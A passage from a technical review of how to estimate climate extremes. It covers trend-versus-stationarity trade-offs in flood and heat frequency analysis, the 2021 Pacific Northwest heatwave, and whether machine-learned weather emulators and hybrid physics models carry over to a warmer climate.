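Every term in the product is a forecast, so the formula is only as reliable as the projected trend. Serinaldi and Kilsby (2015) stress in *Stationarity is undead* that a model that assumes change must hold for the whole design life, and they accept one only when analysts can identify a well-defined mechanism behind the change.

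### When a trend is worth fitting

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, treat the choice between a fixed and a changing model as a trade-off. Including a correct trend removes a bias, but the extra parameter makes the estimate more variable. For a straight-line trend, one can calculate exactly when the reduction in bias outweighs the added variability.

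Suppose a record holds *n* yearly values. Each is a mean that rises by *b* a year plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. An engineer wants the mean *h* years after the record's midpoint. If she ignores the trend and uses the record's average, her estimate is off by *bh*, and chance adds a variance of σ²/*n*. The mean squared error is

*b*²*h*² + σ²/*n*.

If she fits a straight line, the bias disappears, but the fitted slope has a variance of 12σ²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)]. Any error in the slope grows with distance from the midpoint, so the mean squared error is

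12σ²*h*²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)] + σ²/*n*.

The expected squared errors of the two forecasts share the term σ²/*n*, and their remaining terms are both proportional to *h*². Fitting the trend is therefore better when *b*² exceeds 12σ²/[*n*(*n*² − 1)], that is, when the true slope is larger in magnitude than the standard error of the fitted slope. The better choice is the same for ten years ahead as for fifty, but the extra squared error from choosing wrongly grows with the square of the distance *h*.

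For 40 years of data, the threshold is a trend of 0.14σ per decade. At the station where σ is 2 °C, that is 0.27 °C per decade, which is also the current rate of global warming. If the station warms at that rate, fitting the trend and ignoring it work about equally well.

Persistence increases the slope's standard error but does not change the rule. For Hurst-Kolmogorov noise, the variance of the fitted slope is approximately 36σ²(1 − *H*)/(1 + *H*) × *n*^(2*H* − 4). The table gives the break-even slope for a station where σ is 2 °C, both for independent years and for the value of *H* that Koutsoyiannis found for the Greek river.

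| Length of record | Break-even slope, independent years | Break-even slope, *H* = 0.79 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.42 °C per decade | 0.67 °C per decade |
| 40 years | 0.27 °C per decade | 0.47 °C per decade |
| 60 years | 0.15 °C per decade | 0.29 °C per decade |
| 100 years | 0.07 °C per decade | 0.16 °C per decade |

A station warming at 0.27 °C per decade would need about 64 years of such persistent data before fitting the trend worked better than assuming a fixed climate. Fitting a trend is harder to justify for floods. For a river whose yearly peak has a standard deviation of half its mean, and whose mean peak grows by 5% per decade, fitting the trend would become the better choice after about 50 years if the years were independent and about 80 with *H* = 0.79.

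A trend exactly at the threshold would pass the usual 5% significance test only about one time in six, so an engineer who waits for significance will ignore many trends that would have improved the estimate. This supports Milly and colleagues on type II errors. The calculation also supports the critics, because many gauges have records too short for a fitted trend to help.

A planner can instead take the slope from climate models or from a whole region's records. If that slope is wrong by *e* per year, the error is *e*²*h*² + σ²/*n*. This is smaller than the error from ignoring the trend whenever *e* is smaller than the trend, so even a projection that is wrong by half is an improvement. It is smaller than the error from using the slope fitted to the station's record whenever *e* is smaller than that slope's standard error. Milly and colleagues argue for this approach. They want climate theory,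 models, data and expert opinion to inform the trend together, rather than the historical record alone.

Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warn that an unreliable projection can increase the bias as well as the variance. In the formula, this happens when *e* exceeds *b*, for example when the projection has the wrong sign. The sign of the change is clear for hot days in most places. But Lins and Cohn wrote in 2010 that the sign, size and timing of the change in floods on a particular river were unknown and possibly unknowable.

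This applies to the mean of a variable whose trend stays linear. A 100-year level shifts by the same amount as the mean only if the spread and the shape of the tail stay the same.

### The heatwave of June 2021

In late June 2021, temperatures in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and Canada broke records by several degrees. Lytton, British Columbia, reached 49.6 °C, and the heat killed an estimated 619 people in the province. Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, found that the hottest day of 2021 was about 5 °C above the usual yearly maximum.

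According to Fischer (2023), in *The record-shattering 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, a fixed curve fitted to the data up to 2020 gives such an event an infinite return period. A curve that follows the warming does little better, giving a probability of zero or nearly zero. Bercos-Hickey, O'Brien and Wehner (2022), in *Anthropogenic Contributions to the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, fitted a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution to each US station's summer maxima for 1950–2020 and let its location parameter rise with greenhouse gas forcing. At most stations, the 2021 temperature was above the fitted distribution's upper limit.

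Extremes in the region had been warming about twice as fast as the planet, which raised the upper limit of the GEV distribution by a degree or two over the period of record. The event exceeded the limit by much more than that. Accounting for the trend therefore helped little, because the main error was in the estimate of the tail.

Philip and colleagues added the 2021 value to the data and refitted the curve, which gave a return period of about 1,000 years in the current climate. They noted that this assumes the heatwave came from the same distribution as earlier ones. On that assumption, the event would have been at least 150 times rarer without human-caused warming, and an equally rare heatwave would have been about 2 °C cooler. Bercos-Hickey and colleagues rejected the assumption. At most stations a GEV distribution fitted the earlier data well, but the fit failed a standard test once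 they added 2021. They think they can learn little from such a fit about how much warming changed the odds. Instead, they re-simulated that week's weather without the warming and found it 0.8 to 1 °C cooler.

Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining the unexplainable*, blamed the apparent failure of statistical methods in the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave on analysing each station alone. A heat dome that settled over one valley in 1960 could have settled over the next, so neighbouring records help show what a station might experience. Their model links 438 stations and includes greenhouse gases, El Niño, drought and urban growth. They fitted it without any 2021 temperatures, and more than 96% of the temperatures the stations then recorded were below its estimated upper limits. Berkeley Lab's *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*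 presents this as proof that the event did not break statistical methods.

That is an improvement, but a temperature below the model's upper limit may still be extremely unlikely. The researchers also designed the model after the event, knowing what it had to accommodate. In addition, the model uses each summer's drought index, which nobody can know decades ahead.

*When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* describes a different fit to Portland's temperatures, with a long upper tail and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. The paper attributes the tail to the city's maritime climate, in which summer temperatures are skewed towards rare hot days. Zhang and colleagues cite a large set of climate model simulations in which comparable departures from normal occur about once in 100,000 years. The estimates run from 300 years to never, and most of that range comes from assumptions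 about the tail and about which data to pool.

*Data-driven upper bounds and event attribution for unprecedented heatwaves* (2024) reports that heatwaves in Russia and France, like the one in 2021, passed the upper limits fitted beforehand. In *The challenges of assessing low-likelihood temperature extremes with empirical data*, researchers at a meeting of the same community around 2023 asked whether the standard changing-GEV method is biased. For heat, assuming a fixed climate is clearly wrong, and adding a trend corrects the middle of the distribution far better than the extreme end. A later section covers whether learned models can do better at the extreme end.

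### Tests on flood records

Flood records allow a fairer comparison, because there are many of them and researchers can hide the later years. *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies* did this with 1,250 US records of yearly peak flow. The first half of each record served to fit three models, and the second half to judge them:

- a fixed curve;
- a curve whose parameters follow a trend, extended through the second half;
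- an "updated stationary" curve, which uses the trend to estimate conditions at the end of the first half and then holds them there.

The fixed curve gave the best predictions overall, and the extended trend was rarely the best. Where people had physically changed the river basin during the first half of the record, the updated curve was strongly preferable to both. These results are roughly what we would expect from the trade-off when data are noisy and records are half-length. They also fit the critics' view that a model should adjust for a known local change but should not extend a trend of unknown cause.

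Even with more rivers, the test would be limited because both halves of each record come from the past, when warming affected floods less than it will in the future. A method that was rarely worth using then could become worthwhile as this effect grows.

Another option is to split a record at an abrupt change and fit a separate curve to each part. *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions* examined 84 US gauges with more than a century of data, 18 of them on nearly undisturbed rivers. Splitting the records where a statistical test detected such a change improved some estimates, depending on the region and type of site.

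The Red River of the North, which runs through Fargo in North Dakota, shows how splitting a record can go wrong. The proceedings edited by Olsen and colleagues include a talk by Pat Foley of the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose expert panel had divided the river's record into a dry period up to 1941 and a wet one since. Using only the wet period lowered the estimated 500-year flood from 80,000 to 67,000 cubic feet per second. The average flood was larger in the wet period, but floods varied much less, and that variation matters more for so rare an event. Foley worried about telling a city that it could lower its levees because the river had become wetter.

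Serinaldi and Kilsby reanalysed the Red River along with two other published examples. They concluded that the uncertainty about a changing model's form can cancel any gain in accuracy when analysts choose the model only because it fits the record. In such cases they recommend a fixed model with wide uncertainty limits that allow for persistence. Serinaldi (2018), in *Untenable nonstationarity*, later extended the criticism to inferring nonstationarity from trend tests. Lins and Cohn (2011), in *Stationarity*, had already preferred a fixed model where understanding is poor, writing that "humility may be more important than physics".

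### Where the two sides agree

By 2015 the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both accept that hydrologists should adjust for dams and paving, that every model needs a stationary random part, and that a trend fitted to one short record is a poor basis for predicting the future. Milly and colleagues endorse Montanari and Koutsoyiannis's call to combine physical models with statistics. They share the critics' fear that untested methods could lead to gross overdesign or catastrophic failure, and they concede that nobody has yet found a replacement for stationarity.

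The critics have also shifted their position. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari would keep a fixed model but widen its uncertainty when no credible prediction exists, and Lins and Cohn suggest something similar for climate change. Milly and colleagues rightly point out that making the future more uncertain than the past changes the probability distribution, and so is a form of nonstationarity. The two positions differ little in practice, because an engineer who follows either will use a wider range than the classical calculation gives.

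Researchers still disagree about how much weight to give projections. The evidence favours different answers for different hazards. For ordinary heat extremes, the cause and direction of change are established, so the better default is to let the distribution's location parameter vary with global temperature. For river floods with no known local cause of change, a fixed curve has predicted better so far, provided that its uncertainty includes persistence and that someone keeps checking it against new data. Official practice is still unsettled. USGS's *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* notes that the federal guideline for flood frequency offers no advice on nonstationarity.

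Some hydrologists now try to avoid extending a flood curve. The European Geosciences Union article *Doing flood frequency hydrology in a non-stationary climate* (2026) recommends using a weather generator, a statistical model that produces artificial but realistic weather. The analyst runs a simulation of the river with several thousand years of this daily weather and counts the floods. Heavy rain on wet soil or melting snow then produces floods in the simulation as it does in the basin. The generator is fitted to observed storms, so the method still depends on whether the storms it produces are right for a warmer climate.

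## The case that weather learned from the past carries over to a warmer climate

An extreme value curve describes how often the hottest day of the year exceeds a given level, and warming changes that directly. Many developers of learned models instead fit how the atmosphere changes over the next few hours, which they expect to be more stable. They argue that a model that learns this well enough can generate the weather of a climate nobody has measured, and that a planner can then count the heatwaves in its output.

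### From six-hour steps to a climate

Emulators of the atmosphere are usually autoregressive, which means that each prediction becomes the input for the next. Let *x*(*t*) be the state of the atmosphere at time *t*: the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point of a global grid. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*, write the step as

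*x*(*t* + Δ*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *f*(*x*(*t*), *x*(*t* − Δ*t*), …),

where Δ*t* is often six hours and *f* is a neural network that predicts the change. The developers feed the network a state from ERA5, compare its prediction with the ERA5 state six hours later and adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference. They repeat this for tens of thousands of moments in the record.

Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained their emulator, ACE2, to predict only two steps, or twelve hours, ahead. They started it from the weather of January 1940 and ran it for 81 years, about 118,000 steps. At each step they supplied the observed sea surface temperature and sea ice, along with the sunlight and the carbon dioxide concentration, and ACE2 calculated the rest.

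Small errors grow so quickly in the atmosphere that about two weeks after its start, such a run no longer matches the real weather. A storm it produces over Ireland in March 1987 never happened. The run can still have the right number of storms in a typical March, and its climate consists of such statistics, as in a physics-based model.

By that standard ACE2 did well. Its yearly global temperatures matched ERA5's with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Two runs of SHiELD, a physics-based model, that differed only in their starting weather matched each other with an R² of 0.97. Most of the 81 years were in ACE2's training data, but it did about as well in 2001–2010, which Watt-Meyer and colleagues had held back from training. It also ran for 1,000 years with repeating ocean conditions without drifting.

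### Why the steps might carry over

Condensing water vapour will release the same heat in 2070 as it did in 1990, and air will still accelerate from high pressure towards low. According to this argument, which Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also make, warming changes a model's inputs but not the relationship between those inputs and the weather it predicts.

Many of the new inputs will also be new only locally. The 49.6 °C at Lytton was far outside the local record, but deserts elsewhere reach such temperatures, and an emulator applies one network to the whole globe, so it may be able to use what it learned from them. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found some support for this, since a model trained without one ocean basin's strongest cyclones still had some skill at forecasting them there. The argument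 is weakest for the hottest and most humid conditions. The warmest tropical seas of 2070 may have no counterpart anywhere in ERA5, and O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest failed on air from a warmer tropics.

Physics-based models also depend on the past, because developers tune their approximations of clouds and convection largely against the observed climate. Even after tuning, they can perform poorly. Baxter and colleagues found that physics-based models overestimate the 1981–2014 warming of the tropical upper troposphere (roughly 10 to 15 km up) by almost a factor of two, even when given the observed sea temperatures. Earlier research links the error to clouds and convection.

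ACE2-ERA5 and a 37-run ensemble of NeuralGCM, Google's hybrid model, came closer to the observed warming than physics-based models did. This is a good reason not to treat physics-based models as a perfect benchmark, but it is little evidence of which kind of model will be right in 2070. When Google retrained NeuralGCM under the rules of the AI Model Intercomparison Project, it warmed the upper tropics more strongly, much as physics-based models do. When carbon dioxide was held fixed, ACE2-ERA5 lost nearly all of its warming in the tropics and over land.

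### Forecasts started in three climates

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested the argument by giving learned weather models starting conditions from climates they had not been trained on. They ran ECMWF's AIFS, GraphCast, and Huawei's Pangu-Weather without retraining. All three had learned mainly from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 or 2018.

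Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of three years, 3,285 forecasts in all. The year 1955, about 1.4 K colder than 2023, represented the pre-industrial climate, because nobody has the data to start or check a forecast for that period. The year 2023 represented the present, and 2049 in a physics-based simulation with a 9 km grid represented the future, 2.9 K warmer than pre-industrial times and 1.5 K warmer than 2023. Rackow and colleagues scored each forecast against the dataset that had supplied its starting state.

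The typical error in near-surface temperature grew with forecast length about as fast in 2049 as in 2023, and somewhat faster in 1955. Rackow and colleagues infer that the processes driving weather over a few days may not differ fundamentally in a warmer climate. For the first two days, AIFS was even more accurate in 2049 than in 2023. They suspect this is because the 2049 simulation ran on a version of ECMWF's physics-based model, and ECMWF had fine-tuned AIFS on data from that model. The 2049 test was therefore probably easier than forecasting the real 2049 will be.

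The average error was less reassuring. The table gives the drift in global temperature during the forecasts.

| Model | 1955 (colder) | 2023 | 2049 (warmer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | about +0.03 K per day | no clear drift | −0.04 K per day |
| GraphCast | about +0.03 K per day | no clear drift | close to zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.03 K per day | −0.03 K per day | −0.07 K per day |

AIFS warmed in the cold year and cooled in the warm one, so in both it drifted towards the climate of its training data. GraphCast's drift in 2049 was near zero overall because warming over the tropical oceans cancelled out cooling over land. Pangu-Weather cools in every climate, but it cooled by an extra 0.04 K per day in 2049, the same amount as AIFS. Over land, all three models drifted most in the places where 2049 differed most from 2023. They also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where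 the simulated sea ice had shrunk. None of them takes sea ice as an input, and Rackow and colleagues suggest adding it, along with ocean and soil variables.

A drift of 0.04 K per day is 0.01 K per six-hour step, which hardly affects a forecast score. If it continued, however, it would erase the 1.5 K difference between 2023 and 2049 in less than six weeks. Similarly, *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the carbon dioxide input barely affected a single six-hour forecast by ACE2-ERA5. But in a sister version trained on SHiELD, holding carbon dioxide fixed removed about 86% of the 1995–2014 trend in the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, which rises as the air below it warms. Training on short steps therefore does little to make a model get such effects right, even though they determine the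 climate of a long run.

The experiment is an early one, from 2024, and its models now have successors. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) found the same kind of cold bias in real forecasts of northern winters from 2020 to 2025 by Pangu-Weather and NVIDIA's FourCastNet. Pangu-Weather's forecasts for land were 0.26 K too cold two days ahead, and FourCastNet's were 0.35 K too cold. In the eastern United States, the forecasts most resembled temperatures from 20 to 25 years earlier.

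Some of the bias can be corrected. Pantiukhin and colleagues used language-model agents, under human supervision, to find and edit the weights that produce Pangu-Weather's near-surface temperature. The edit reduced the model's cold bias after 60 days from 2.09 K to 0.78 K, averaged over 24 starting dates. All the dates were from the training period, so the edit corrected the cooling that Pangu-Weather shows in any climate. It is unclear whether it would also reduce the extra cooling in a warmer one.

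### Why risk assessors want cheap simulations

ACE2 simulates about 1,500 years in a day and is about 700 times as energy-efficient as SHiELD at the same resolution, so an analyst can count rare events instead of extrapolating from a fitted curve. If an event has a yearly probability *p*, a simulation of *N* independent years contains about *Np* such events, and the estimate of *p* has a relative standard error of roughly 1/√(*Np*). On average, a forty-year record contains 0.4 hundred-year events. A 10,560-year simulation contains about 106, which gives an error of about 10%. For a thousand-year event, the error is about 31%.

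*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) used 10,560 years of emulated weather to study extremes in the United States. The emulator produced values beyond the range of ERA5, so it did more than replay its training data. However, the square-root formula covers only sampling error. If the emulator's storms are 10% too weak, simulating more years will narrow the uncertainty around an estimate that is still too low. The paper therefore makes its conclusions conditional on the emulator imitating real weather well, and calls for more work on whether it does.

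**Large ensembles.** Risk assessors can also ask what else a particular season could have brought. Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part I*, designed a way to do this for the summer of 2023, then the hottest on record:

1. They trained the same network 29 times on ERA5, each time from different random weights. The 29 models are about equally plausible, and the differences between them represent uncertainty about the model.
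2. For each model they looked for small errors in the starting state that would grow fastest. They added random noise to the state, ran the model forward, shrank the resulting difference between the noisy and clean forecasts, and repeated the process. The fastest-growing pattern comes to dominate.
3. They added each of 128 such patterns to the starting state and also subtracted it, which gave 256 starting states per model and 7,424 forecasts in all.
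4. They ran every forecast for 15 days and began again from the next day's weather, for all 92 days of June, July and August.

The companion paper, *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), describes the resulting ensemble, which amounts to about 28,000 years of weather and took 18,432 GPU-hours to compute. The team chose its size because it takes about 7,000 draws from a bell curve to get one that is four standard deviations from the mean. The ensemble captured heat extremes that smaller ones missed. But every forecast began from an observed state in 2023, so the ensemble shows how that summer might have unfolded and does not directly estimate the odds of such extremes in 2050.

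Emulators may also miss processes that make heat persist. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) reports that emulators lose land memory, the tendency of dry or wet soil to stay that way for weeks. Emulators are also limited in local detail, which *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) addresses by generating storms at 3 km resolution with less than a three-hundredth of the usual computation.

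**Rare-event sampling.** An analyst interested only in thousand-year heatwaves wastes nearly all the computing in an ordinary ensemble on unremarkable summers. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, use an emulator to concentrate the effort, while a simple physics-based climate model called PlaSim produces the weather. They trained the emulator on 100 years of PlaSim output and looked for week-long heatwaves beginning on 1 August in France and the US Midwest:

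1. They start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July with slightly different weather and let them diverge for about two weeks.
2. Every five days from then on, the emulator makes 100 quick forecasts from each run to the target week. The average forecast temperature is the run's score.
3. The algorithm tends to copy runs with high scores and stop runs with low ones, keeping the total at 400. It slightly alters the surface pressure in each copy so that the copies diverge.
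4. It adjusts each run's weight to undo the selection. A run that it expected to copy twice counts half as much in the final probability, and a survivor that had an even chance of being stopped counts double.

With 400 runs, the method gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, the limit of the 50,000-run PlaSim ensemble used as the reference. An ordinary 400-run ensemble was accurate only up to about 50 years. For a 10,000-year event, the method generally reduced computing more than a hundredfold, though in France it improved the precision of the probability estimate by closer to tenfold.

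Lancelin and colleagues also ran the emulator 50,000 times by itself. Its forecasts were good enough to pick out promising runs, but its return periods were wrong even for events that happen every few decades. This is a strong argument for using learned models to guide physics-based ones, and a reason to be cautious about estimating the frequency of extremes from emulator output alone. The test used a fixed climate, and it shows how well the method reproduces PlaSim but not how well PlaSim reproduces the weather in France.

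**Constructed gray swans.** For an emergency planner, one plausible disaster may be enough to test a plan. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, altered the weather around Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022, to create a storm like Hurricane Sandy, which turned west into the US East Coast in 2012. They used NeuralGCM, because software can calculate how any change in its starting state affects the forecast. They searched for the starting state that minimised

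(forecast − target)² + *a* × (change to the starting state)² + *b* × (change in the first hour)²,

where the forecast is the height of the 1000 hPa pressure level near Sandy's landfall point 48 hours later, and the target is a very low value, corresponding to an intense storm. The second term keeps the new starting state close to the real one, and the third suppresses unphysical noise.

In each round, the search runs the forecast, works backwards to find small changes to the starting conditions that would reduce the total, and makes them. Over the first hundred or two rounds, the storm's endpoint moved from Nova Scotia to the mid-Atlantic coast. Over the rest of the 1,000 rounds, the storm deepened to a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough of low pressure in the upper air, which merged with the hurricane. The same method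 worked for four other Atlantic hurricanes. Hakim and Agrawal note that Whittaker and Di Luca had used a similar search on the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave and found a version 3.7 K hotter than the hottest in a 75-member ensemble.

The method doesn't estimate how likely the storm is. Hakim and Agrawal made 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size, and none produced a storm close to the constructed one. At its coldest, the trough was about as cold as the record low for that time of year at a weather-balloon station in Virginia, so the storm is near the edge of what has occurred. The model's 2.8° grid, with points roughly 300 km apart, is too coarse to resolve a hurricane's core. A planner could use the storm to test an evacuation plan but not to set a 100-year flood level.

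### Does a warm start give away the answer?

The main objection to the three-climates experiment is that each forecast began with the warming already in it. The starting state for a day in 2049 contains the warmer air and extra moisture, so even a model that changed nothing would keep them for ten days. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* illustrates this with recent winters, in which a forecast that repeated the weather of nine days earlier had a more up-to-date average climate than FourCastNet or Pangu-Weather. AIFS lost about 0.4 K of the 1.5 K of warming in ten days. A projection for 2070 has no observed state to start from, so the model has to produce the warming from the forcing.

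Rackow and colleagues accept part of this and note that their forecasts follow the path of whichever simulation supplies the starting states. Beucler and colleagues go further. A projection estimates how the statistics of weather respond to greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use in combinations that nobody has observed, and they write that learning this response from observations alone "appears infeasible".

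The best reply from supporters of this view is a test in which the starting weather gives the models no information about the period they simulate. *Deep Learning Atmospheric Models Reliably Simulate Out-of-Sample Land Heat and Cold Wave* (Meng, Hakim and colleagues, 2025) tested NeuralGCM and DLESyM, a fully learned emulator. Each model made 100 runs from 1900, starting from random weather states between 1980 and 2020 and using observed sea surface temperatures. NeuralGCM also received sea ice data. Both models were trained on data from about 1980 onwards, so 1900–1960 was outside their training data, and it was about 0.5 °C cooler than the following fifty years. Their yearly global heatwave frequencies had a correlation of 0.73–0.74 with a reanalysis of the period, and their cold wave frequencies 0.81–0.84. HiRAM, a physics-based model run the same way, had correlations within the same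 ranges but smaller regional errors.

This test is better evidence than a ten-day forecast, but it is easier to pass than it looks. Meng and colleagues defined a heatwave as at least three days above the 90th percentile for the time of year, and calculated that percentile separately for each model and period. A model that was 1 °C too warm throughout 1900–1960 would therefore have scored just as well. The models were also tested on a climate cooler than their training data, whereas planners need predictions for a warmer one. Finally, the models were given observed ocean conditions, which determined much of the result.

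Defenders can reply that ocean conditions have to be supplied from outside the emulator. Rackow and colleagues propose that a conventional simulation provide the future climate and that learned models add the detail and the extra ensemble members. The warm start is then part of the design, and the emulator only has to produce the right weather for the climate it is given. This is a more modest and defensible claim than saying that a model has learned atmospheric rules that always hold, but it still requires the emulated atmosphere to respond correctly to a warmer sea. Henn (2026) reports in *Introducing AIMIP* that the models disagreed widely when the intercomparison project's organisers abruptly warmed the ocean by 2 or 4 °C. Watt-Meyer and colleagues do not expect their own model, ACE2, to simulate a doubling of carbon dioxide properly.

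Henn suggests that this may matter less for sampling climate risks within the years a model was trained on. The evidence for that use is already fairly good, provided that someone checks the emulator's extremes as Lancelin and colleagues did. Such sampling would help a planner who wants the odds of a heatwave in today's climate, which are hard to estimate from a forty-year record.

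## The case that learned models need physics or simulated futures

A drain that opens today may still be in use in 2076, but no weather data exist for that year. In Tandon's article, William Collins says that finding data about the future is the central challenge for climate scientists who use machine learning. In the same article, Doug McNeall suggests using AI to emulate or speed up physics-based models instead of relying only on data-driven ones, because projections have to describe climates outside the observational record and people's confidence in those projections comes from physical understanding.

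The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2026) writes in *AI and climate modeling update* that emulators learn "correlations which they assume persist", rather than learning physics and then applying it.

The atmosphere will obey the same physical laws in 2076, but on this view a model fitted to past records may not have learned them. Many functions fit the record equally well but disagree outside it, as the sea-based and gas-based models of land warming did. Beucler and colleagues add in a 2026 review that the record contains only one slow response to forcing, during which the various forcings changed together. Choosing between the functions therefore requires information from outside the record, either a physical law written into the model or a simulation that applies such laws to a warmer planet.

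Developers tune physics-based models to the past too, and nobody can verify those models against a climate that has not happened. Beucler and colleagues concede this, and note that such models still disagree about how much the planet will warm for a given rise in carbon dioxide. But tuning adjusts only some of a model's parameters. Energy conservation and the absorption of heat by carbon dioxide do not depend on the fit. This is a good reason to trust the direction of the models' response, but a weaker reason to trust its size.

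Early learned schemes, built without added physics or simulated futures, could fail in much warmer climates. In 2018 Rasp, Pritchard and Gentine trained a neural network to stand in for convection and other processes too small for a climate model's grid. It worked in simulated climates 1 to 2 K warmer than the one it was trained in but made large errors at 4 K. O'Gorman and Dwyer's random forest failed in a similar way that year. Researchers have since tried three main remedies: rewriting the inputs, keeping part of the physics, and training on simulations of many climates.

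### Inputs that keep their range

The maximum amount of water vapour that air can hold, its saturation humidity, rises by about 7% per degree, so 4 °C of warming raises it by about 31% (1.07⁴ ≈ 1.31). Suppose the most humid air in a training set holds 20 grams of vapour per kilogram and could hold 25 at its temperature, which makes its relative humidity 80%. On a similar day in a climate 4 °C warmer, the air holds about 26 grams and could hold about 33, so its relative humidity is still 80%. A network that takes grams of vapour as input has no training examples at 26, but it would have plenty at 80% if it took relative humidity instead.

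Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021), in *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, which *Science Advances* published in 2024, rewrote three inputs this way:

- They replaced the amount of water vapour with relative humidity.
- They replaced temperature with the buoyancy of an imaginary plume of air rising from near the surface. The plume and the air around it warm together, so the difference between them changes much less than either temperature.
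- They divided the heat that evaporation carries away from the surface by the dryness of the air just above it. What remains depends mostly on the wind, which warming changes little.

The test used simulations of a planet covered by ocean. The networks learned to predict the heating and moistening that small-scale processes cause in each column of air. They were trained on a climate 4 K colder than a reference similar to today's and tested on a climate 4 K warmer than the reference, a difference of 8 K. The table gives the mean squared error, in W² m⁻⁴.

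| Method | Cold climate, as in training | Climate 8 K warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 288 | 759 |
| Linear regression, rewritten inputs | 295 | 671 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 |
| Neural network, rewritten inputs | 169 | 422 |

In the cold climate the two networks were almost equally accurate, so a test there would not have shown which one would fail. In the warm climate the ordinary network's error grew almost thirteenfold, and linear regression was much more accurate. The network with rewritten inputs had an error within about 17% of the 362 achieved by a network trained directly in the warm climate.

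The rewritten inputs helped less with a change of geography. When the researchers moved the networks from the cold ocean planet to a planet with continents, the error was 1,098 with the original inputs and 297 with the rewritten ones, compared with 242 for linear regression. The network's error fell below that of linear regression, to 224, only after they added a standard training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

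Finding good substitutes by hand is slow, and a substitute can discard something that matters. In the example above, 80% relative humidity means 20 grams of vapour in one climate and 26 in the other, and a storm can draw more rain from the second. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, therefore let a network find its own substitutes. Their network turns the temperature and moisture at each level of an air column into three new variables and makes its predictions from two of them. Its training minimises a weighted sum:

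*a* × (error in reconstructing the original inputs) + *b* × (error in predicting today's outcomes) + *c* × (difference between the two climates).

For each of those two variables, the last term measures the gap between the sorted values from the present climate and those from a climate 4 K warmer. This pushes the network towards variables with the same range in both climates. The method needs inputs from the warmer climate, such as temperatures, but not outcomes.

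Liu and O'Gorman compared the results in a simulated ocean world. Under 4 K of warming, the average R² fell from 0.72 to 0.26 for a network with the original inputs, from 0.72 to 0.46 with relative humidity and buoyancy, and from 0.75 to 0.53 with the learned variables. Both changes to the inputs helped, but even the best method explained only about half the variation in the warmer climate. Liu and O'Gorman regard 4 K as a stringent test and suggest that a more practical use would be to train on recent decades and predict the next few.

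Rewriting the inputs can correct an input shift but not a relationship shift. The evidence for it so far comes mostly from offline tests, in which researchers compare predictions with stored simulation data. A scheme that passes an offline test still has to work inside a running climate model, where its own errors change the next inputs.

### Equations for the flow, a network for the rest

Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023), in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*, built the hybrid model NeuralGCM by keeping the equations that physicists know well and learning the rest. In simplified form, the state of the atmosphere *x* changes at the rate

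d*x*/d*t* = *D*(*x*) + *N*(*x*, *F*).

*D* contains the equations for large-scale motion and heat on a rotating planet. *N* is a neural network that supplies the effects of clouds, radiation, rain and small-scale turbulence. *F* stands for outside conditions: sunlight, sea surface temperature and sea ice. The network processes one vertical column of air at a time, with the same weights everywhere on Earth.

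Developers of earlier hybrid models trained their networks separately and then inserted them into a climate model. Kochkov and colleagues wrote the flow equations in software that can calculate how any change in the network's weights alters the forecast, which let them train both parts together. They compared whole forecasts with ERA5, starting with 6-hour forecasts and extending them to as long as 5 days, so the network learned to work with the equations and with the consequences of its own errors.

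Some evidence suggests that keeping physical equations in a learned model helps. Kochkov and colleagues trained versions of NeuralGCM and GraphCast on data up to 2017 and tested both on 2018–2022. GraphCast's error grew as the test years moved further from its training period, while NeuralGCM's showed no clear trend. But the climate changed only slightly over those five years, and when the sea surface was made 4 K warmer, NeuralGCM's response differed from what its developers expected.

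That weakness plausibly comes from what *N* contains. Physics-based models already handle large-scale flow better than other parts of the atmosphere, while clouds and convection cause much of their disagreement about future warming. In NeuralGCM, the network computes those processes, along with radiation, and the model has no carbon dioxide input. The equations of motion it retains therefore do not capture how a greenhouse gas heats the air.

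The Climate Modeling Alliance (CliMA), described in the 2026 review by Beucler and colleagues, keeps more of the physics. Its model calculates radiation explicitly, conserves mass and energy, and uses learning for processes such as the mixing of air between clouds and their surroundings. CliMA also uses a data-driven model for snow, because snow today covers a wide range of latitudes and altitudes, and the developers think it plausible that this range includes the conditions of a warmer world. A modeller can choose what to learn from data by checking whether the range of conditions across different places today includes those expected in a future climate.

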